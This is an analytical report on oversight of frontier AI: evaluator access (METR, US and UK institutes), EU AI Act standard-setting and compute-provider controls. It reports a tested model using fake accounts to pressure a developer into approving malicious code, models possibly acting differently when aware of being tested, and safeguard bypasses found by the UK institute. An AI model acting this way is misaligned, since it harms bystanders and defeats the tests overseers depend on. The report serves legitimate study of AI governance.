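*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate but gave readers little idea how close the estimate was to two.

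### How much evaluators get to see

METR's work on Anthropic over 13 months shows how much access can vary even between one evaluator and one fairly willing developer.

| Published | What METR examined | What it had to work with |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A pilot report on sabotage by Claude models | Redacted and unredacted drafts, internal material, written answers, staff interviews |
| March 2026 | A sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
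| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | The model, through an online interface, and a little extra information |
| October 2026 | The misalignment section of the August report | The internal version of the report |
| November 2026 | How far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | A private report and extensive other non-public data |

Access varied from job to job because the two sides agreed terms for each one separately. The October 2026 review drew on less material than the pilot a year earlier, even though the models had become far more capable and Anthropic itself rated the risk higher.

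METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents used inside their companies. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This suggests that a developer can protect most of its secrets without hiding the reasons for an evaluator's conclusions, at least when it has agreed to take part.

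Broader studies are less encouraging. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) concludes that outside evaluators often have too little time, information and access to the model. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for legal protection for good-faith research, because researchers who have no agreement with a developer can lose their accounts or face legal threats for probing a model's weaknesses. A small university group is much more likely than METR to be in this position.

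### The US centre and the White House

A government institute does not need a developer's goodwill to pay its staff, but the US institute shows that it can have other problems. The Biden administration set it up within NIST as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements to give it their major new models before and after release, but no law required other developers to sign one.

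In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026), the change moved the emphasis away from safety. In a later executive order, President Trump asked developers to submit new models for review but did not require it. The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months.

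By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls it "tiny" and reports that it had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), drawn from the same reporting, says that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to Euronews' *Washington's AI safety watchdog left leaderless* (2026), critics feared that the centre might soften its findings on dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons to suit the industry.

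There is a case for closer ties to the White House, because test results are more useful if they reach someone who can act on them, and some, such as a working method for attacking a power grid, are too dangerous to publish. But an informal reporting line leaves few records, and if a centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether politics has changed a result. Officials could play down a bad result to help one company. They could also exaggerate one to punish another, and the administration was reportedly already blocking some releases.

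### The UK institute and the international network

The UK's institute is larger and more settled. The government announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when it shifted attention towards crime and national security. Its annual budget was about £66 million in 2025. Ministers created it inside a government department without legislation, so they could also narrow its purpose without going through Parliament. In 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised a law to make the institute more independent and developers' testing commitments binding, but the government repeatedly postponed the bill.

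The UK institute's access to models has improved but has never been guaranteed. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not let it test models before release, although the prime minister had announced at a summit five months earlier that they would. Later that year, it and the US institute jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2025, however, Google gave the UK institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model was public.

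The institute has used this access to produce findings that developers might not have volunteered. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though doing so had become much harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. These findings are useful to the public and to the developers, who can fix the weaknesses.

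The institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5 produced a more alarming result. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer, who had nothing to do with the test, to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. The disagreement is a good sign for the institute's independence. The institute published an incident report even though the harm had occurred during its own testing.

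National institutes also compare methods. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members include Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the UK and the US. Members have run joint exercises, testing the same model, often in different languages, to see whether small differences in method change the result. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network cannot inspect a company or require its members to use a common test, although some writers want to build international governance around it.

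### Developers' consent and ministers' support

Private evaluators depend on developers for access. If Anthropic ended its arrangement with METR, METR could still test the public models and criticise what Anthropic published, but it could no longer see what happens inside the company, where models now do much of their most sensitive work. METR must therefore consider whether harsh criticism will end its access. It may well publish anyway, but like a credit rating agency, it can lose work to a more agreeable rival.

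Government institutes, like METR, depend on developers' consent, and they also depend on ministers. A developer finds it harder to refuse a government than a charity, and an institute can work with classified information that METR would never see. But a minister can remove a director, change the institute's priorities or stop it from publishing. METR's donors have no comparable control over a review already under way. The American centre lost its director and its publications within a few months, while METR published more than ever.

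The two kinds of evaluator could therefore partly protect each other. Private reviewers might still report a problem if a government institute went silent, and an institute might still have access if a developer shut out its critics. This works only if they don't all depend on one decision by the same company, but at present a developer could shut out both by withdrawing its consent.

### The case for binding access and accreditation

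Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large American banks. But bank examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's records. The bank cannot redact their findings or end the arrangement, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. Gyges's main objection to METR's role is that Anthropic can revoke all of METR's authority. A law could remove that objection by giving qualified evaluators a right to test models, read internal safety documents and publish a summary, with an independent official to settle disputes over redactions.

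The EU has partly done this. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can in certain circumstances demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer that refuses. The right belongs to the Commission, so an organisation such as METR would get access only if the Commission appointed it. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

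If the law gives evaluators a right of entry, somebody has to decide who qualifies. Under accreditation, a recognised body would check an evaluator's competence, security and conflicts of interest before regulators accept its work. Governments have long done the same for laboratories that test food and medical samples. If the planned Standards Authority took on this job, the companies under examination would help decide who may examine them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) suggests four levels of assurance, from a limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the developer. Labelling METR's reviews of October and November 2026 with such levels would have made it obvious that they deserved different degrees of trust.

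Security is the most serious practical objection to wider access. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Attackers have already targeted METR, which disclosed that in 2026 they stole a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Tests can also endanger other people. All four incidents that Anthropic investigated took place in tests built by one outside partner, because a faulty set-up connected the models to the open internet. These risks are good reasons to make evaluators work on the developer's premises and meet strict security rules, as METR's six employees partly do, but weaker reasons to let the developer choose its evaluators or edit their findings.

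There are also too few people who can do the work. Developers can pay far more than a charity or a ministry, and experts have increasingly moved to them. A law that required a deep review of every frontier model might produce a rush of auditors who can do little more than complete a checklist. It would be safer to begin with a handful of developers and the riskiest models, and to expand as evaluators train more staff.

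The most serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. METR could not find the limits of Mythos 5 even with its hardest tasks, and by August Anthropic's best tests of automated research had become too easy. Rare behaviour is even harder to catch. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, but the behaviour would occur about 100 times a day among customers running a million tasks daily. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 runs without dangerous behaviour. These calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, which Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about.

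No one can show that a model is safe, so certifying one as safe would be unjustified, and might do harm if it made customers or regulators less careful. Evaluators still have good reason to seek access, because internal documents and past incidents are more valuable when tests are weak. METR's most important finding in its October review came from reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. A sensible law would give evaluators the right to see such evidence now, but would not require models to pass a test before release until better tests exist.

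## European standards for the AI Act: committees whose work carries legal weight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets binding requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring or police use in investigations. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must make them accurate and let people oversee them, but the Act does not specify how accurate they must be or what kind of oversight they need. Private committees are writing most of this technical detail as standards. A company that follows these standards gets a legal benefit that no IETF standard offers. Unlike the Standards Authority planned in the United States, the committees need a public body's approval before their standards have legal effect.

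### How a private text gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the details to harmonised standards. For AI, the process has five steps.

1. The European Commission formally requests standards. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, to cover ten aspects of AI.
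2. Experts in the two organisations' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, draft the text in working groups that look for consensus.
3. The national bodies put the draft out for public comment and vote on it. Each settles its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and the original request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
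5. Under Article 40 of the Act, authorities must then presume that a system meeting the standard conforms to the requirements it covers.

The presumption is not conclusive, and a company may ignore the standard, but it then has to show in some other way that it complies. For most high-risk systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the provider can avoid an outside assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards.

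The Commission left a third organisation, ETSI, out of its request. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that officials thought American and Chinese companies had come to dominate ETSI.

### From Article 17 to EN 18286

Article 17 of the Act requires providers to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incident reporting. JTC 21 had an obvious starting point in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. SC 42, the AI committee of the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, developed it. European standards bodies have agreed to give international standards priority if they meet the needs of EU law. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, large American technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001.

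The difficulty was that the Act and ISO's management standards define "risk" differently. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO's standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Suppose a bank finds that its credit-scoring tool may wrongly reject some applicants. Under ISO's definition, the bank could weigh that danger against the risk that more testing would delay a profitable launch, but under the Act's definition, the lost profit is not a risk.

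The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, citing this difference and the standard's different overall purpose. JTC 21's experts then went through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and replacing the rest. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. The result, EN 18286:2026, became the first harmonised standard under the Act. The Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

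The Commission therefore does reject texts that large companies favour. But SC 42 still influences European standards. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 had under development in late 2024 closely resembled international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of the ISO/IEC standards, and six of those editors worked for companies. A Huawei executive chaired SC 42. European consumer groups and trade unions have no automatic place in SC 42, so they may not see a text until others have settled its main terms.

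### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled one. It found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, adding others whom colleagues had named in posts, and checking conference profiles.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
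| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones, including four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM. The Commission put the total at more than 200 experts, so the list is incomplete. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who reports their membership online. That may be too confident, since consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their membership.

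The European Commission has given two different accounts of who the experts are. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry held the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, in its reply to a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, it cited a survey by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

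Both counts could be roughly right. If all 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's list had described themselves as independent, the company share would be only 38 per cent. But consultants don't have to declare publicly who pays them, so those who call themselves independent may have undisclosed clients. Outsiders cannot check the survey because the results are on a password-protected platform.

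CEN and CENELEC did not give Corporate Europe Observatory a membership list. In a statement attached to the Commission's reply, they wrote that they had gone beyond their usual practice to inform the public, with a JTC 21 website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Their rules still keep working documents internal, and their code of conduct bars participants from naming other attendees without their consent. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert. Nobody can therefore measure company influence on this committee, whose standards have legal effect, as researchers could at the IETF from millions of public emails.

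A headcount also misses the most important differences between members. An official on one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Multinationals can join the national body in every country where they have an office. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions at a meeting, and later learning that they all had the same line manager. Company representatives hold 56 per cent of the places on the French committee, 50 per cent on the British and 58 per cent on the Dutch, according to Euronews (2025). Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. They must present the position their national committee agreed, but they can influence that position beforehand.

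### The cost of taking part

An expert usually has to join a national standards body, pay its fee and cover travel to meetings. The time required is often a bigger obstacle. Natalia Giorgi, who follows the work for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), said gathering comments and attending meetings was a full-time job. Another participant, from a non-profit, needed nine months to get access to the documents.

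EU law gives four organisations the right to take part in standards work but not to vote, and the EU helps fund them. The Commission's average annual grants are €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC. These grants cover all their work on standards, so only part of the roughly €4.2 million goes to AI. The Commission's 2025 evaluation concluded that EU money offset most of their costs, but that they still struggled with the length and expense of the process.

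The money has had some effect. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ETUC leads the inclusiveness group. ANEC has experts in every working group. Smaller organisations, including the children's rights group 5Rights, also take part. But a group without a vote has to persuade the other experts, and then hope that national committees, where companies are stronger, accept the result.

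### What an engineer cannot calculate

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to reduce a system's risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable". Engineers can measure how often a system makes mistakes, but they cannot determine from that rate how many mistakes people should have to accept.

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to flag fraudulent claims from two groups of 10,000 people. One group has 1,000 fraudulent claims and the other has 500. In both, the system catches 80 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest claims. In the first group it flags 800 fraudulent claims and 450 honest ones, so 36 per cent of its flags are wrong. In the second it flags 400 fraudulent claims and 475 honest ones, so 54 per cent are wrong. The system is fair if fairness means equal error rates, but unfair if fairness means that a flag is equally reliable in both groups. No useful system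 that sometimes flags honest people can satisfy both definitions while the groups have different rates of fraud. Somebody has to choose between the definitions and decide whether 925 wrongly flagged claims are too many.

Critics argue that a standards committee lacks the expertise and the mandate to make such choices. Earlier harmonised standards dealt mainly with product safety, such as whether a toy catches fire, and the AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights. Giorgi accepts that standards can usefully supply technical details but argues that "you can't give [decisions about] fundamental rights to private organisations". A committee can also avoid the choice by writing a procedure instead of a limit. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, acknowledged that standards tend to focus on process, which makes an outcome harder to enforce. A company could follow every step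 for detecting bias and still sell a biased system.

The Commission answers that it keeps control throughout. It writes the request, has seven officials registered as observers on JTC 21 and decides whether to cite the resulting standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can withdraw the standard. If the standards prove inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41.

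These are serious safeguards, and they worked against ISO/IEC 42001. They work best when a draft contradicts the Act, because officials can then cite the words it violates, and are weaker where the Act leaves the answer open, as it does with "acceptable". The Commission also holds that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content once that content complies with the law. A choice between two measures of fairness might be treated as technical content, although it determines who suffers from the system's mistakes.

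### Two court rulings

The EU's Court of Justice has limited how far standards bodies can treat harmonised standards as private documents. The first case, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose after floors and walls cracked in a Dublin building. The builder blamed the crushed rock underneath and sued the supplier. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for such material. The Court held that it could, because a standard that the Commission has requested, monitored and cited forms part of EU law, even though a private organisation wrote it. It also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the supplier had broken its contract.

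Two non-profits asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, partly to protect the copyright of the standards bodies, which earn money by selling the texts. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. The Commission must therefore disclose, on request, any cited standard, which should now include EN 18286, but the ruling did not abolish the copyright.

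Corporate Europe Observatory relied on both cases in its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, and that the 2024 ruling therefore does not cover the drafting process. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, arguing that their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that makes AI. That objection to the ban is fair, but it does not justify keeping affiliations secret.

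In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission subjects standards to "meaningful substantive review", but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. Her suggestions are not binding, so the drafters' identities can remain confidential unless the standards bodies change their rules or the EU changes the law.

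### Missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August. In October, their governing boards approved exceptional measures to speed up the work. Small drafting groups would finish the most delayed texts, and a standard that passed the public enquiry could be published without a separate final vote. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. Faster work was necessary, but shorter deadlines favour organisations with full-time staff.

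In May 2026 the Parliament and the member states postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing. Most of these rules had been due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. By late October 2026, EN 18286 was the only standard available and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff have since updated.

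The legislators had a reasonable argument for waiting, since small companies in particular would have struggled to comply without standards. But a private committee's delay also postponed people's legal protection by 12 to 16 months. Companies that expect the rules to cost them money have little reason to hurry. Some people involved suspected large technology firms of deliberately slowing JTC 21 so that work would stay at the international level. They offered no proof, and disagreement over an unusually difficult task could explain much of the delay.

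The Commission could instead adopt common specifications, but it told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so at that stage. It preferred to consider guidance, which it could produce sooner but which carries no presumption of conformity.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act provided for a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because their developers had to comply from August 2025, long before any standard could be ready. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to chair the work and write the text. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. The Commission published the final version in July 2025.

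| | Harmonised standards | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
| Authors | JTC 21's experts | Independent experts appointed by the AI Office |
| Approval | National bodies, then the Commission | The Commission and member states |
| Company's benefit | Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to show compliance |
| Position in late 2026 | One cited | In use since August 2025 |

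Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model developers had workshops with the chairs without other groups present, and repeated the complaint in *Coded for Privileged Access*. The developers did have better access, but they did not write the text, and not all of them liked the result. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, arguing that it went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

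The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, since it would mainly check whether they followed the code. It can also take their commitments into account when setting fines. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and explain how it does so. But as the Parliament's note points out, only a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for these models.

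The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires a developer of the most capable models to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The developer must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. But the code lets each developer define its own criteria for an acceptable level of risk, which it must justify to the AI Office. The developer is therefore the first to make the difficult judgement that also arises under Article 9.

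### Do providers now set their own standards?

In *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, published in Just Security in June 2026, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argues that companies are defining their own legal requirements throughout AI regulation. He points to laws that use general terms such as "accuracy" and leave the details to standards that do not yet exist. Companies still have to document how they comply, so they supply the missing definitions. When somebody later complains of harm, courts and regulators may have little else to consult, and the company's account becomes the law's meaning in practice.

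Cofone gives the example of the Dutch tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. A published standard for acceptable error rates might have forced officials to stop sooner, but none existed. He attributes this gap partly to money and industry pressure, and partly to training, because engineers think about how systems fail, lawyers think about responsibility and rights, and few people can do both. For example, the Act requires human oversight and accuracy in separate articles, but does not resolve what to do when people cannot effectively oversee the most accurate system. He wants lawyers and engineers to draft such provisions together.

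Cofone describes the incentives convincingly but overstates how far the handover has gone in Europe. The main duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so providers have not yet had to certify anything under them. A company's own document carries no presumption of conformity, and a regulator can reject it. Even a cited harmonised standard did not bind the Irish court in the *James Elliott* dispute. Cofone also writes as though companies were filling in for public bodies that had failed to do their job, but the EU deliberately gave the drafting to private organisations in which companies already had a large role.

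The argument is more worrying for the standards JTC 21 has yet to finish. Cofone's test is whether a regulator can judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. A risk management standard that required each provider to set and record its own acceptable level of risk would fail that test, and citing the standard would give the provider's choice a presumption of conformity. EN 18286 does little to resolve this concern because it covers a company's management procedures. A committee could set firmer limits in the standards on risk management, data and human oversight, but those are still unfinished.

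## Cloud and chip companies: compute providers as gatekeepers

Training a frontier AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Many developers rent these from cloud companies, which buy a large share of them from Nvidia. Developers can ignore an evaluator's advice, but they depend on compute providers, who therefore have de facto authority over them, much as browser makers have over certificate authorities. American lawmakers have tried for several years to turn some of this authority into delegated authority, with little success so far.

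### Why chips are easier to control than software

Anyone can copy a training method or a finished model at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects that can be counted, and they need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. The largest AI data centre known to the research group Epoch AI, an Amazon site for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $35 billion.

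Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had the most, largely because it designs its own chips. OpenAI and Anthropic depended almost entirely on such companies for computing power. Nvidia depends on them too, since four or five customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. A regulator could therefore reach most of the world's AI computing through these five companies.

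Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of AI computing power, and that the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A customer that one provider turned away might therefore find another, although it would struggle to get tens of thousands of chips in one place.

### Four jobs for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposed using compute providers as intermediaries between governments and frontier developers. Banks already play a similar role when they identify customers, keep records and delay suspicious payments. The proposal gives providers four roles, and the table shows what was technically possible when the paper appeared.

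| Role | What a provider can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Securing systems | Guard buildings, update hardware, run firewalls | Reliably stop expert, state-backed attackers, or make up for a customer's own poor security |
| Keeping records | Log who pays, which chips they use and for how long | Record the customer's code, data or purpose |
| Verifying activity | Check identities, recognise large training runs, estimate the computing used | Confirm what data a model learned from, or whether the developer ran a safety test |
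| Enforcing rules | Suspend an account or reduce its chips | Pick out one forbidden model among a customer's other work |

A provider can recognise a large training run without reading any code, because the run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with heavy traffic between them and little to the outside internet. A model answering the public's questions produces a different pattern. But the provider cannot tell from the pattern what the model is for. Training a model to design vaccines could look the same from outside as training one to design toxins.

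Software that identifies customers' workloads also makes mistakes. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues describe, it identified the type of AI model a computer was running with 95 per cent accuracy. Suppose a provider had the same error rate when it checked 1,000 large jobs, ten of which were training runs that it was legally required to report. It would probably catch nine or ten of them, but it would also wrongly flag about 50 other jobs, so about five of every six flags would be wrong. Providers would need to ask customers to explain flagged jobs before reporting them to a regulator.

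Some newer chips have a sealed area that can prove a fact about a computing job, such as which data it used, without revealing anything else to the provider. This could eventually let a developer prove that it had run a required test. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested the method on commercial systems.

The security role assumes that providers are trustworthy. For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China and elsewhere to maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems, under the supervision of American "digital escorts". Senior Pentagon officials said they had not known about this until ProPublica's reporters discovered it. Congress then banned the practice (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*). If the US military could miss this in its own supplier, an ordinary AI company has little chance of checking how well a provider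 protects the company's models.

### A training run split in two

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of that size would take about 60,000 H100 chips 90 days, if the chips worked at 34 per cent of their top speed.

An H100's top speed is roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. The total is therefore 60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7.8 million, or about 1.6 × 10²⁶. The estimate was generous, since about 38,000 chips would reach the threshold. A customer could keep each provider's figure below the threshold by splitting the work between two providers.

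| Arrangement | What each provider records | Operations at each provider | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 60,000 chips for 90 days | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Two providers, one after the other | 60,000 chips for 45 days | 0.8 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Two providers at the same time | 30,000 chips for 90 days | 0.8 × 10²⁶ | No |

If the customer moves from one provider to the next, either could still become suspicious, because the customer is using enough chips to cross the threshold in a couple of months. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to measure the rate of use as well as the total. If the customer uses both providers at once, each sees a smaller and less remarkable job. But the two halves of the model have to exchange data constantly over long distances, which makes training slower and more expensive.

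Splitting a training run across providers to stay under the threshold gets harder as models grow. A run ten times the threshold would need at least ten providers, and few companies have enough chips to be one of them. Providers could also compare records to detect split runs, but sharing confidential information about customers who may be their competitors could break competition law.

A developer with its own data centre has no need to split its training runs across cloud providers. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and xAI trained the model on its own chips. A reporting rule for providers would have relied on xAI to report itself.

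### Customer checks, remote access and chip location

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies, and foreign firms that resell their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those who trained very large models. The rule did not cover American customers, though their models could be just as dangerous. Critics thought checking every foreign customer would harm privacy and American sales but do little to stop hackers. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had called for the reporting requirement, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

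Congress has since concentrated on China. Export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but the Commerce Department does not treat cloud computing as an export, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). A company barred from buying a chip can therefore often rent one in another country. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act. The act would let the department require licences for remote use of a controlled item, and punish violations, where that use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as quoted by Baker McKenzie.

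The bill then went to the Senate. IAPS's research brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. On 30 July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) still described the bill as moving through Congress. Even if it passes, providers will not know their duties until the department writes the rules.

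Two members of the House introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Each provider would decide whether to report, even though it might lose a large customer by doing so.

The Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, would require advanced chips to have a built-in way to verify their location before they can be exported, and would give the Commerce Department 180 days to implement the requirement, according to Legis1. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)).

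A computer at a known location can check how far away a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. This could reveal that a chip had moved from Singapore to Shanghai, but not that a company in Shanghai was renting a chip that stayed in Singapore. Location checks therefore cannot replace controls on remote access.

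In July, senators planned to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website. Cooper and Burke (2026) record in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's version had passed only the armed services committee. By early December, there was no sign that either the location bill or the remote access bill had become law.

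The Commerce Department has moved faster on its own. On 16 November it released an interim final rule to close a chip loophole. Interim final rules normally take effect before the public has commented. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive.

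### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Providers can already withdraw service under their own contracts, without any of these laws. In the best-documented recent case, the Guardian reported on 6 August 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

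Microsoft had already reviewed the Israeli military's use of its technology that spring and said it believed it had kept its human rights commitments. Fortune noted that Microsoft did not name the outside firm that helped or publish that firm's report. After the Guardian's article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September, before that review was complete, Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's storage and AI services.

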